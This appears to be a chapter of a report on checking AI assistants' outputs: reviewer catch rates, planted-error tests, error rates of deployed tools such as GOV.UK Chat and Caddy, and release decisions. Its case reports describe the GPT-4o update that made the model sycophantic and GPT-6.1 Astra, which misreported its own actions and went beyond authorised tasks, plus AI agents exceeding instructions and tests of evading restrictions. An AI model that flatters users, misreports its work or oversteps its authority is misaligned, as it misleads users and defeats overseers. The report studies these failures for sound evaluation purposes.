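Reviewers who write down their own answer before seeing the AI's have something to compare it with. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a proposal for overseeing AI in software development, treats this step as necessary for effective review. The evidence for answering first is thin. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, both when the AI gave the first opinion and when it gave the second. This result supports using the AI but doesn't show that either order is better.

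All the doctors who used CORA answered before seeing its output, but they still caught only about a third of its errors, partly because they had often made an error themselves. When they were right at first and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer 65% of the time. A caseworker who writes a full answer and then compares it with the assistant's draft also saves no time, so the office should probably reserve this method for a few high-stakes questions, such as appeal deadlines.

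A second reader helps most when the two readers miss different errors. If two programmers each caught 39% of hidden defects independently, together they would catch 63%. But catch rates in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. A second programmer of similar ability would raise the catch rate to 94% on the easiest task but only to 15% on the hardest. The organisation would pay for two reviews of every output and gain little on the errors that most need attention. Studies of visual search disagree on whether a second reader reduces the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare.

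Software can be a cheaper second reader for some kinds of error. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted citation errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5, with tools for looking up cases, found 84.4% of them. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are right, was only 55%. These two figures imply that about 41% of its flags were right, so a lawyer would have to dismiss roughly three false alarms for every two real errors found. GPT-5 also needed an average of 15 steps per excerpt. The checking could still be worth its cost for a court filing, where one invented case can lead to sanctions, but it would be expensive for routine letters.

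### Planted errors as a remedy

Airport security systems insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage to train screeners and monitor their work. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students searched displays of L shapes for a letter T, which appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. Each student did one block without planted targets and one with 50 extra displays followed by feedback. Some students saw the extra displays together, and half of these displays contained a T. Other students saw them scattered through the block, and all of them contained a T.

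Both arrangements raised detection in the ordinary displays without noticeably increasing false alarms. The extra displays increased the number of searches by 20%, and students took about 8% longer to decide that an ordinary display had no target. Later experiments suggested that planted targets work mainly by making targets seem more common, and that they mostly help people find targets that look like the planted ones. A caseworker who often sees planted deadline errors might therefore get better at spotting wrong deadlines but no better at noticing a missing exception.

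Other attempts to counter the low-prevalence effect have mostly failed. Becker and colleagues list several, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the display they had not looked at. A rule that caseworkers must spend at least two minutes on each draft could also fail, because a caseworker can keep a draft open that long without checking the parts that matter.

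### When review reduces errors

Review can work very well when the reviewer already knows what the text should say. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-written medical notes, reports that clinicians' checks cut clinically significant errors in notes from speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who took part in a consultation can compare the note with their own memory of it, but a caseworker checking text about an unfamiliar benefit rule has nothing to compare it with unless the rule is on the screen.

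Subject knowledge also matters. In the programming experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, although the groups had only seven and six people, respectively. How often participants normally used AI agents made no difference. This suggests choosing reviewers for their knowledge of benefits rather than their familiarity with AI.

The value of a review depends on both the errors it removes and the errors it adds. CORA raised the doctors' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, but CORA alone was right in 87.5% of the decisions. Using its answers without review would have produced 92 errors, compared with 128 in the doctors' final answers. The doctors corrected 31 of CORA's errors but gave a wrong final answer in 67 cases where CORA was right.

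The result shows that a human check can make a good system worse, but it does not mean that dermatologists should stop checking AI advice. The test used questions from public collections that may have been in the model's training data. On free-text questions about recently published cases, CORA was right only 62% of the time when it used Llama 4, so doctors would have had many more errors to correct.

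If a share p of outputs is wrong, and reviewers catch a share r of the errors but make a share w of the correct outputs wrong, the error rate falls only if p × r is greater than (1 − p) × w. For example, if the office's assistant is wrong 2% of the time and caseworkers catch 34% of its errors, review adds more errors than it removes when caseworkers spoil more than 0.7% of the correct answers. At a 20% error rate, that limit rises to 8.5%. Human review is therefore most valuable for the doubtful answers that an answer gate selects, and a light check of every answer from an accurate system may achieve little.

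### From simulated tasks to daily work

Experiments contain many more errors than routine work does, which probably inflates the measured catch rates. The share of wrong outputs in these studies of generative AI ranged from 12.5% for the dermatology questions to about 67% for the programming tasks, counting the visible failures, whereas the benefits office wants at most 2%. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a study in which researchers deliberately included more cancers than usual, warns that this may have made readers more vigilant. It recommends relying on the comparisons between groups and not treating the correction rates as estimates for ordinary screening.

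Planted errors may also differ in kind from real ones. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* found errors in 14.6% of 800 consecutive real reports, a lower density than in its artificial test sets, and omissions were the most common type. An experiment that plants errors mostly by changing numbers and names would test reviewers on errors that are easier to detect than omissions.

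Other differences could make reviewers perform better in daily work than in the experiments. Volunteers have little at stake, do not know the patient or claimant, and often cannot consult a colleague or the full record. Staff who use a system for months may also learn where it fails. The comparisons between aids should therefore carry over to daily work better than the catch rates do, so an organisation that depends on its reviewers needs to measure their catch rate.

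### Measuring an organisation's own catch rate

The benefits office could run a blind test in its caseworkers' normal queue:

1. Collect wrong answers that the assistant has really given, and build new faulty drafts of the same kinds, including omissions.
2. Tell caseworkers that the queue will contain test drafts, but not which ones, and insert them at normal workloads.
3. Have the software hold back every test draft, so that no claimant receives a planted error.
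4. Count how many planted errors caseworkers correct or stop, and how many sound drafts they make worse.
5. Show caseworkers what they missed.

Measuring reviewers' catch rate may also improve it if they see the results. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could account for some of the rise.

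The test drafts have to look like real ones. Airport screeners recognise some planted images as artificial, and *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* reports that others show threats where a terrorist would not put them, because they would be too easy to find. Using test drafts that contain the assistant's real mistakes avoids much of this problem.

A small test leaves a lot of uncertainty. If caseworkers caught 35 of 50 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate would run from about 55% to 82%. If they caught 80 of 100, the office could be 95% confident that the rate was above the 71% it needs, at least for errors like those in the test. At six minutes each, 100 test drafts take ten hours to review, but are too few to compare individual caseworkers, who might see only ten each.

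*Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests a check that takes less work: comparing how often reviewers override the system with the system's known error rate. If 21% of drafts are wrong and caseworkers change only 7% of all drafts, they cannot be catching more than a third of the errors. A high override rate is less informative, because some changes may be unnecessary or harmful. A specialist can check whether they are by grading a random sample of drafts after review, which also measures how caseworkers handle real errors.

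Planting faulty drafts can change the catch rate by making errors more common. If 21% of a monthly queue of 2,000 drafts are already wrong, adding 100 faulty ones raises the share only to about 25%. If the assistant improved until just 1% of the queue was wrong, the same 100 drafts would make errors nearly six times as common, and caseworkers might be much more alert than usual. The office could plant fewer drafts each month and combine the results over a longer period. It should also keep planting them after the first good result, because the catch rate may fall once the planting stops.

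## Observations of systems in use after approval

Most experiments on reviewers use volunteers and planted errors. Once a system is in daily use, researchers can count its errors on real records and questions. Most of the published error rates are well above the benefits office's 2% limit, although some are calculated per statement and others per whole answer.

### Summaries of hospital records

In an August 2026 preprint, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated IP Insights, a tool that summarises patients' notes inside Epic's electronic record system, in a group of seven hospitals. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), they collected 706 summaries from 445 hospital encounters and built an automated detector that split each summary into single statements and flagged the hallucinated ones. They developed the detector on 30 summaries, compared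 it with physicians' judgements on another five, and ran it on the remaining 671, where it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 statements.

That figure is the share of individual statements that were flagged. An average summary contained about 60 statements, about seven of them flagged, so few summaries can have been free of flags unless the errors were concentrated in a minority of them. A slightly wrong date also counts the same as an invented diagnosis. The rate is eight times the 1.47% of sentences marked in Asgari and colleagues' evaluation of medical text, but the two are hard to compare because a long sentence can contain several statements and clinicians did the marking in that study.

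The detector and the physicians agreed on 96.95% of the 295 statements in the five validation summaries and disagreed on nine. Assuming the detector made errors at the same rate elsewhere, the true rate would be about 8.7% if all nine disagreements were false alarms and about 14.8% if all nine were misses. The uncertainty is wider than this range because statements from the same summary are not independent and five summaries are a very small sample.

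The tool drew on an average of 5.8% of the notes available for each patient. Using so few notes makes omissions like the missing transplant assessment in San Diego more likely, and a hallucination rate does not include omissions. Because hospital notes repeat one another, the tool did not necessarily miss 94% of the relevant information.

The researchers compared 385 pairs of summaries in which the tool had generated the second to replace the first, and the two summaries had the same meaning in only 37.9% of pairs. A physician's check of one summary therefore does not cover another that a colleague may generate later.

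In a survey, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use and 45.9% were comfortable relying on it with little verification. Yesil Science interprets the second figure as deep scepticism, but an average summary has about seven flagged statements, so the figure could equally indicate too much trust.

Some hospitals may never have separately decided to approve such a tool. Idem Labs' *Activated, Not Audited* (2026) reports that 70–80% of hospital AI arrives as a feature switched on by default, without a formal selection process. Idem Labs argues for outside evaluation of these tools and may have an interest in a high figure. The paper also reports that clinicians use Epic's summary feature more than 16 million times a month. A hospital that accepts the default has no release gate of its own and depends on the supplier's tests and on each physician's willingness to check the original notes.

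### AI drafts that clinicians edit

Requiring a clinician to edit and sign a draft is a human answer gate. NYU Langone Health in New York tried this with summaries of hospital stays, using a generative tool in its Epic system for 100 general medicine admissions. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* reports that resident physicians changed a smaller share of the text in AI-written summaries than in physician-written ones. The senior physicians who reviewed the notes flagged more inaccuracies in those that began as AI drafts.

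Residents might edit an AI draft less because it is better written, or because they read it less critically. The extra inaccuracies suggest the second explanation, although senior physicians who knew which notes came from the AI may have looked harder for mistakes in them. Measuring the share of errors that residents catch would require counting the errors in each draft before and after editing. The studies of speech-recognition notes in *For the record* did this and found a large fall in errors, but those clinicians were checking a record of their own words.

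Stanford Medicine ran a similar pilot with a tool called MedAgentBrief. Physicians used AI-written text in their final note for 57% of 384 discharges, and missing details were the main concern, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). Physicians used none of the text in the other 43%. This is a form of rejection, but it is weak evidence of the drafts' accuracy, because physicians may ignore a good draft when they are busy or accept a bad one because they trust the tool.

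AI drafts can also include information that physicians miss. One physician in the pilot told Stanford University (2026) that a summary had highlighted a patient's anaemia, which was not central to the hospital stay but was something the patient's regular doctors needed to know about. A fair comparison would therefore also count errors and omissions in notes that physicians write without AI.

The pilot ended in October 2025, and MedAgentBrief stayed in routine use for another six months. Stanford turned it off in April 2026 because the supplier of its record system was about to introduce a similar tool. The pilot results do not apply to the replacement, so the hospital would need to test it separately.

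### GOV.UK Chat

The closest real counterpart to the benefits office's assistant is GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions using guidance on the UK government's website. The Government Digital Service (GDS) has been developing it since 2023 and has published results from several stages.

The first experiment used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with RAG and had five phases, with a review of the data after each. The first three phases were internal and included attempts by officials to break the system. A dozen users tried it in the fourth phase and 1,000 invited users in the fifth. Experts then marked a sample of answers for accuracy and completeness. In *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), GDS concluded that the answers fell short of the accuracy needed for a site like GOV.UK. A few contained hallucinations, mostly in response to ambiguous or inappropriate questions.

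Users were less critical than the experts. Of the 157 people who answered a survey, nearly 70% found the responses useful. Some dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. Because people are less likely to check what a government body tells them, it has reason to set a stricter threshold than a little-known company.

GDS kept the system in testing and ran two public pilots before releasing it.

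| Stage | Users | Questions | What GDS reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pilot | 10,136 | 23,838 | 1,084 pairs of questions and answers |
| App pilot | 641 | 2,670 | Answers to 1,338 questions within the tool's scope |
| First weeks after release in the app | More than 7,800 | More than 15,000 | Continuous monitoring, with possible problems flagged for people to review |

According to an October 2025 transparency record from DSIT, GDS's parent department, the app pilot allowed at most 2,000 users for four weeks, after which GDS would remove access. GDS had already completed a data protection assessment and security checks. The system also used a language model to check each response for tone, quality and any attempt to give advice before the user saw it.

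DSIT relied on users for human review, and they received links to the source pages and a reminder to check them. This left the checking to the group that had shown misplaced confidence in the first experiment. A claimant who understood the rules well enough to notice a missing exception would have had less reason to ask.

In *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), GDS reported that accuracy had risen from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90%. Subject experts and automated tools assessed the answers, and an answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards for published GOV.UK content. Many of the inaccurate answers covered only part of the question, and GDS did not separate incomplete answers that could cost someone money from harmless ones, so the remaining 10% does not measure how often answers were false or materially wrong.

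The system answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure applies only to the answers it gave, about 79% of in-scope questions received an accurate answer, 9% received an answer that was not accurate, and 12% received no answer.

GDS changed almost every part of the system between the first experiment and the release. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes five areas of work:

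- **Source material.** GDS filtered out unsuitable pages and split the rest into sections that kept their headings. In the first experiment, some pages had been too long for the system to use.
- **Search.** It gave more weight to current and authoritative documents.
- **Question handling.** It sorted questions by type and had the system ask for clarification when a question was ambiguous.
- **Writing the answer.** It replaced the model with one of Anthropic's Claude models, rewrote the instructions, and allowed partial answers when GOV.UK did not cover the whole question.
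- **Safety checks.** It added one check on questions and another on answers.

Each change had to improve at least one of six qualities, such as factual accuracy or completeness, without making the others worse. This rule prevents a team from improving accuracy by making answers shorter and less complete. But it compares each version with the previous one, so it cannot show that the latest version is good enough.

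GDS reported the accuracy GOV.UK Chat had reached but gave no minimum it had set beforehand. In 2024 it had judged the system against what GOV.UK requires. In 2026 it described 90% accuracy as in line with industry benchmarks and said that GOV.UK Chat answered government questions more accurately than popular consumer assistants. The comparison with those assistants is relevant because people who cannot get an answer from GOV.UK Chat may ask one of them instead. But an organisation can choose a favourable comparison once it has the result, and people can also read the guidance or telephone the department.

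GDS released the tool to GOV.UK app users on 26 March 2026 without publicity and announced it on 14 May. The delay let staff watch how people used it before the number of users grew. GDS said in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) that performance since March had matched the recent pilot. If so, and if all of the first 15,000 questions were within scope, about 1,300 answers fell short of the GOV.UK standard.

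The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, a UK body that helps people on low incomes with tax, tested the tool in May with a series of common tax questions. The group reports in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) that accuracy appeared to be below 90%, though its sample was much smaller and covered only tax. The tool correctly explained that £5,000 of bank interest does not in itself require a tax return. But it told a user who was giving a house to a sister that no capital gains tax would arise. UK tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the user could owe a large sum.

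Another answer was hard to mark as simply right or wrong. A user with a pension of £33,000 asked whether to repay a winter fuel payment. The tool replied "No", then advised checking whether total income was above the £35,000 limit. Someone with other income who stopped reading after the first line would be misled. An automated check for each required fact would probably pass this answer because it includes the caveat.

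In *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), the Government Digital Service (GDS) was still calling the tool experimental in August 2026, although any app user could ask it about tax or benefits. GDS also plans to test it on the main website. The label may encourage some people to check the tool's answers, but it does not reduce the harm from wrong answers to people who don't check.

### Caddy at Citizens Advice

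Citizens Advice, a network of charities in England and Wales, put a person between its AI system and the public. Advisers there help people with benefits, debt, housing and similar problems, and trainees often have to ask a supervisor for guidance. Caddy, which Citizens Advice developed with a UK government AI team called i.AI, drafts the guidance. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes the process:

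1. An adviser asks Caddy a question about a client's problem.
2. Caddy searches GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's own guidance and drafts an answer with links.
3. A supervisor reads the draft, adds any corrections or context, and approves or rejects it.
4. The adviser explains an approved answer to the client, who never deals with Caddy directly.

Six local offices tried *Caddy* for four to six weeks. Supervisors approved 80% of the drafts, and the time to get an answer fell from ten minutes to four. According to i.AI's account, the four minutes include the supervisor's check. That time also includes any waiting, so it does not measure how much staff time each check took.

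Stanford Law School treats the approval rate as a measure of accuracy, saying that Caddy gives correct answers eight times out of ten. This would be true only if supervisors approved every correct draft and no incorrect ones. Suppose they rejected only wrong drafts but caught just 80% of them. Then 25% of the drafts would have been wrong, and 5 of every 80 approved answers, about 6%, would still contain an error. With a catch rate of 60%, about 17% of approved answers would be wrong. Both catch rates are within the range found in the experiments on reviewers. To find the true figure, Citizens Advice would need specialists to mark a random sample of approved answers without knowing what the supervisor had decided.

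The trial did have a control group, and UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* reports results from more than 1,000 calls. Advisers with Caddy were more than twice as likely as the control group to say they were confident in their advice, and one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem. But confidence is a poor substitute for accuracy, since the programmers who missed hidden defects also felt sure of their code.

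The team traced some of the weaker drafts to specialised debt or welfare problems that the two websites did not fully cover, and others to vague questions. Citizens Advice planned to add trusted sources, teach advisers to write clearer questions and have Caddy ask follow-up questions.

The Caddy team also considered relaxing the approval requirement. Some advisers wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves instead of waiting for a supervisor, and the team hoped to build a bank of fully checked answers that would need no further approval. By September 2026, i.AI's *Building better frontline services* described Caddy as sending answers for human checks "when needed". Caddy was in use at more than 40 offices, with over 70 more on a waiting list.

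If supervisors no longer see every answer, the pilot's results do not apply to the current service. In the pilot, supervisors approved 80% of individual drafts. i.AI now reports a 90% approval rating from advisers, but this figure appears to measure their opinion of the tool, so it does not show an improvement. The bank of checked answers is the safer way to reduce supervisors' work, provided someone rechecks each answer when the rules change.

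### Chatbots and voting information

Once a product is on sale, anyone can test it without the supplier's permission. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026), published before the US elections of November 2026, reports results for seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned Dewey Digital to run the test. The test used questions from Google's suggested searches and had collected 151,872 answers by late October.

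In a sample from October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote stated a wrong or outdated fact. The analysts judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or skipping a required step. Even this smaller figure, which approximates a rate of materially wrong answers, is almost three times the benefits office's limit. By Gardner's count, about a third of Claude's answers to these questions were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

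The products also differed in how often they answered. On questions asked in both languages, 32% of the Spanish attempts produced a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% in English. A gate that counted only wrong answers would not count any of these cases as failures, although a voter who gets no answer may also miss a deadline.

A separate test in September had similar results. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that 29% of responses to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, and that 12% could meaningfully mislead a voter. Another 16% were accurate but omitted something useful, such as a deadline or an accepted way to prove identity. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong election date. Results depend heavily on the questions, however. In repeat tests reported by CyberScoop, two models made no errors on questions about three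 states, though their answers were still incomplete.

NPR covered the test in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). In response to Gardner's findings, Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the interface that developers use to build Claude into their own software. The nonprofit replied that it had obtained comparable results on Claude's website. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers.

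Anthropic's explanation is plausible in principle, because a chatbot website can include a search tool, hidden instructions and notices that the underlying model lacks. In 2024, for example, Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* described a pop-up in the Claude chatbot that sent voters to TurboVote, a voting information service. A tester using the developer interface would not see it. About 50 experts who tested five models that year also used developer interfaces, and they rated half the answers inaccurate. The organisers acknowledged in Las Vegas Sun's *AI doesn't have all the answers* that the chatbot websites did not always give the same answers as the developer interfaces.

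The nonprofit's reply weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because "comparable" could still allow a meaningful difference. To settle it, testers should ask both versions the same questions on the same day, mark the answers without knowing which version produced them, and publish both error rates. They should also record the model version, the settings and whether search was on. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a later improvement came from a better product or a different test.

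For organisations that build their own assistants, a good result for the supplier's chatbot does not replace a test of their own system. The benefits office would probably use a developer interface, so safeguards that exist only on the supplier's website would not protect its claimants.

### Legal research tools

Some suppliers of legal research tools advertised that RAG had eliminated invented citations before outsiders had tested their products. Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale put more than 200 questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters for *Hallucination-Free?*, first released in 2024. Each tool hallucinated in 17% to 33% of its answers. The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or if its cited source did not support it, even if that source was real.

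These results are out of date because both suppliers have since changed their products. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI found that three newer legal research products and ChatGPT all scored higher than lawyers who answered the same questions. Its test did not include the tools from the Stanford study, so the two results cannot be used to measure how much those tools have improved. The comparison with lawyers is still a useful addition, because law firms have to choose between tools and people, and both make mistakes.

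### Measuring the effect of the gate itself

Error rates after release measure how well the whole service works, not how many errors the gate prevented. Between the first experiment and the release, GDS changed its model, search, instructions and checks, and the users and their questions changed too, so nobody can attribute the rise in accuracy to any one change.

Caddy's trial comes closest to a proper experiment, but it compared advisers who had both the AI and the supervisor's check with advisers who had neither. The benefit could have been the same even if supervisors had approved every draft unread. To measure the gate's effect, researchers would have to compare groups that use the same AI system with and without the gate.

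The office can check an automated answer gate in use without exposing claimants to extra errors. The software records its decision on every draft, and caseworkers check a random sample of all drafts for errors, including drafts the gate held back. From this sample, the office can estimate how many errors the gate stops and how many it lets through. If the office also checks caseworkers' own answers to the held questions, it can test whether the gate cuts the service's error rate from 5% to 1.8%, as the office calculated earlier.

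Measuring the effect of human review requires a different comparison, because reviewers both correct drafts and introduce mistakes. The office could randomly assign drafts to be reviewed or left alone, then have specialists mark the final text of both groups without knowing which answers had been reviewed. The specialists would have to mark the unreviewed answers before claimants saw them. If review cut the error rate from 5% to 2%, the office would need about 590 answers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At six minutes per answer, marking both groups would take about 118 hours.

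A release gate is the hardest to test because it is used for only a few decisions a year. One method is to run the rejected versions on the same incoming questions as the approved version, without sending their answers to anyone. If the rejected versions make no more material errors than the approved ones, the effort spent on the gate is wasted. A government department with many offices could also introduce a stricter gate in one office after another, in random order, and compare error rates between the offices that have it and those still waiting.

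The UK's official *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (Frontier Economics, 2024) recommends that evaluators consider an experiment first and use other designs, such as comparisons between groups that already differ, where an experiment is not feasible or appropriate.

Workplace experiments are difficult to control. *i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025) reports that people in control groups borrowed colleagues' laptops to use the tool under test. i.AI suggests assigning whole teams instead of individuals, which reduces such borrowing. But answers from the same team tend to resemble each other, so the study needs more of them. i.AI also suggests evaluating a frozen copy of a tool that is still changing. This matters even more when testing a gate, because an update halfway through could change the error rate by more than the gate does.

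An organisation that wants to loosen a gate can use a non-inferiority test, another method on i.AI's list, to check whether a new process is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Citizens Advice could use this test to decide whether experienced advisers may approve Caddy's answers themselves. If 2% of the answers supervisors approved were wrong and the margin was one percentage point, specialists would have to mark about 2,400 answers from each group for an 80% chance of showing that self-approval was acceptable.

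## Case reports of releases blocked, withdrawn or wrongly approved

Researchers have not yet compared gates in that way, so most of what outsiders know about release decisions comes from individual cases. A case report can show that a failure is possible and how it happened, but not how often gates fail, because only some release decisions become public.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Four days later, the company began withdrawing the update because it had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

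Sycophancy produces incorrect outputs when the user is mistaken. For example, a claimant might write that a late appeal surely doesn't matter if they were ill. A sycophantic assistant would be more likely to agree, whatever the rules are.

OpenAI used four main kinds of check before the launch.

| Check | What it measured | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
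| Hands-on testing by experts | Whether the model's behaviour seemed right | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the launch |
| Trial with a small share of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and usage | Users seemed to like it |

The Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. But none of these checks tested specifically for it, and a written standard can't block a release until somebody turns it into a test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the released model clearly had different goals from those the company wanted.

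The hands-on testers came closest to finding the fault. OpenAI staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the company had not explicitly included it in this testing. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

The user trial probably missed the problem because it judged the update partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a training signal based on the same kind of ratings. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes weakened the main signal that had held sycophancy in check, and it notes that such ratings can favour agreeable answers. The benefits office would make the same mistake if it adjusted its assistant to raise claimants' satisfaction scores and then used those scores to approve the release.

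OpenAI had good test results and a trial that users liked, but a few testers had unfavourable impressions of the update. It launched the update because of the users' response, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

The company could have delayed the launch for a few days, asked the testers what felt wrong and tested their suspicion, although it presents the decision as a choice between launching the update and withholding it. For example, staff could have given both versions the same 200 mistaken statements and counted how often each agreed. If the old version agreed with 20 and the new one with 50, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference.

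The GPT‑4o update reached all users within two days. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. A slower rollout, like the quiet first weeks of GOV.UK Chat, might have revealed the fault when far fewer people had the update.

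OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception, but until then had used them more to track progress than to block launches. It could therefore have released an update that made more false statements than its predecessor, though it does not report that this update made more.

After the withdrawal, the company promised to block launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when the evidence was indirect or qualitative and user trials looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight and publish the known limitations of each update.

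These changes are sensible, but testers' qualitative judgments are hard to build into a gate. OpenAI did not say how many testers must object or who may overrule them, so outsiders can't easily check whether it has kept the promise. If each of ten testers independently had a 10% chance of objecting to a sound version, a rule that one objection blocks a release would wrongly block 65% of sound versions. Requiring three objections would cut that to 7%, but could miss a fault that only one tester noticed. The benefits office could instead run a targeted test whenever a caseworker objects, and base the release decision on the result.

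### GPT-6.1 Astra

Seventeen months later, OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October 2026. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without human help, but performed poorly on alignment tests, which measure how well a model keeps to what people want.

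Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks, continuing without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe. Only the first problem concerns incorrect output, but both counted in the decision.

A false report of the model's own actions is especially dangerous because the user often cannot check it. If the benefits office let its assistant submit forms, a claimant wrongly told by the assistant that it had sent an appeal would have no reason to act before the deadline. A caseworker reading only the message would also miss the error, but software could catch it by comparing the message with a log of the forms the assistant submitted.

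OpenAI already had such measurements for the previous model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on deception in coding and deception when a search tool is broken, and a separate section on hallucinations. As with GOV.UK Chat, comparing a new version with the previous one can't show that the new one is good enough.

GPT-5.4, which OpenAI did release, also gave false reports about its work and its use of tools. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been considerably worse, or OpenAI may have become stricter. To tell which, outsiders would need both models' results on the same tests and the pass mark OpenAI applied.

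OpenAI had other reasons to be cautious. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that some AI agents had exceeded their instructions. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. The same test results might not have stopped a launch at a quieter time.

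OpenAI said it would concentrate on making later models safer, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, seven weeks after the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Users gained from the wait if the new model makes fewer false reports. But nobody knows how many errors the decision prevented, because OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra to the public.

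### OpenAI's current release requirements

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after the GPT-6.2 card, divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's staff and public release. According to a summary on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may pause training or withhold the release.

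The requirements closest to a release gate for outputs are these:

1. **Before staff use the model in ordinary work,** OpenAI tests whether it evades restrictions and how easily people can monitor it. It also replays past Codex sessions with the new model, a form of deployment simulation.
2. **While staff use it,** OpenAI monitors the model's work and uses what it learns in the decision on public release.
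3. **Before public release,** it runs more alignment and safety tests and publishes results in a system card. For its most capable models, it also commissions outside tests and reviews the alerts from the period of staff use.
4. **After release,** it looks for misuse and misbehaviour, and investigates any failure of its safeguards.

An internal safety advisory group may review the decision at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. This gives safety staff a formal role in the decision, but both bodies belong to the organisation that wants to release the model.

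The period of staff use should help expose false reports of actions, because staff can compare the model's reports with what it did. It will probably be less useful for checking answers to the general public, because OpenAI's employees rarely need to know, for example, whether a benefit has an unusual appeal deadline.

Most of these requirements concern misconduct and misuse rather than factual accuracy, so a model could pass tests for deception and still give a wrong deadline. The summary includes no maximum rate for such errors, so the benefits office would still have to test its own assistant.

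### Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that used generative AI to summarise patients' conditions and treatment. At least four large Texas hospitals gave the software patient data. The error rate that buyers could see was the company's own advertised figure, a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or less than one in 100,000.

The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated Pieces and announced a settlement in September 2024. His office alleged that the company's accuracy figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed either to explain what such figures meant and how it had calculated them, or to have an independent auditor support its claims. It also agreed to tell customers about known or foreseeable harmful uses of its products.

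By the rule of three, a company would need about 300,000 correctly marked cases with no severe hallucinations to support an upper limit of one in 100,000 on its severe hallucination rate at 95% confidence. One severe hallucination would raise the requirement to about 474,000 cases. At six minutes per case, checking 300,000 cases would take 30,000 hours, or about 16 years of full-time work for one person. A test of 1,000 cases with no severe hallucinations would support an upper limit of only 0.3%, which is 300 times the advertised rate.

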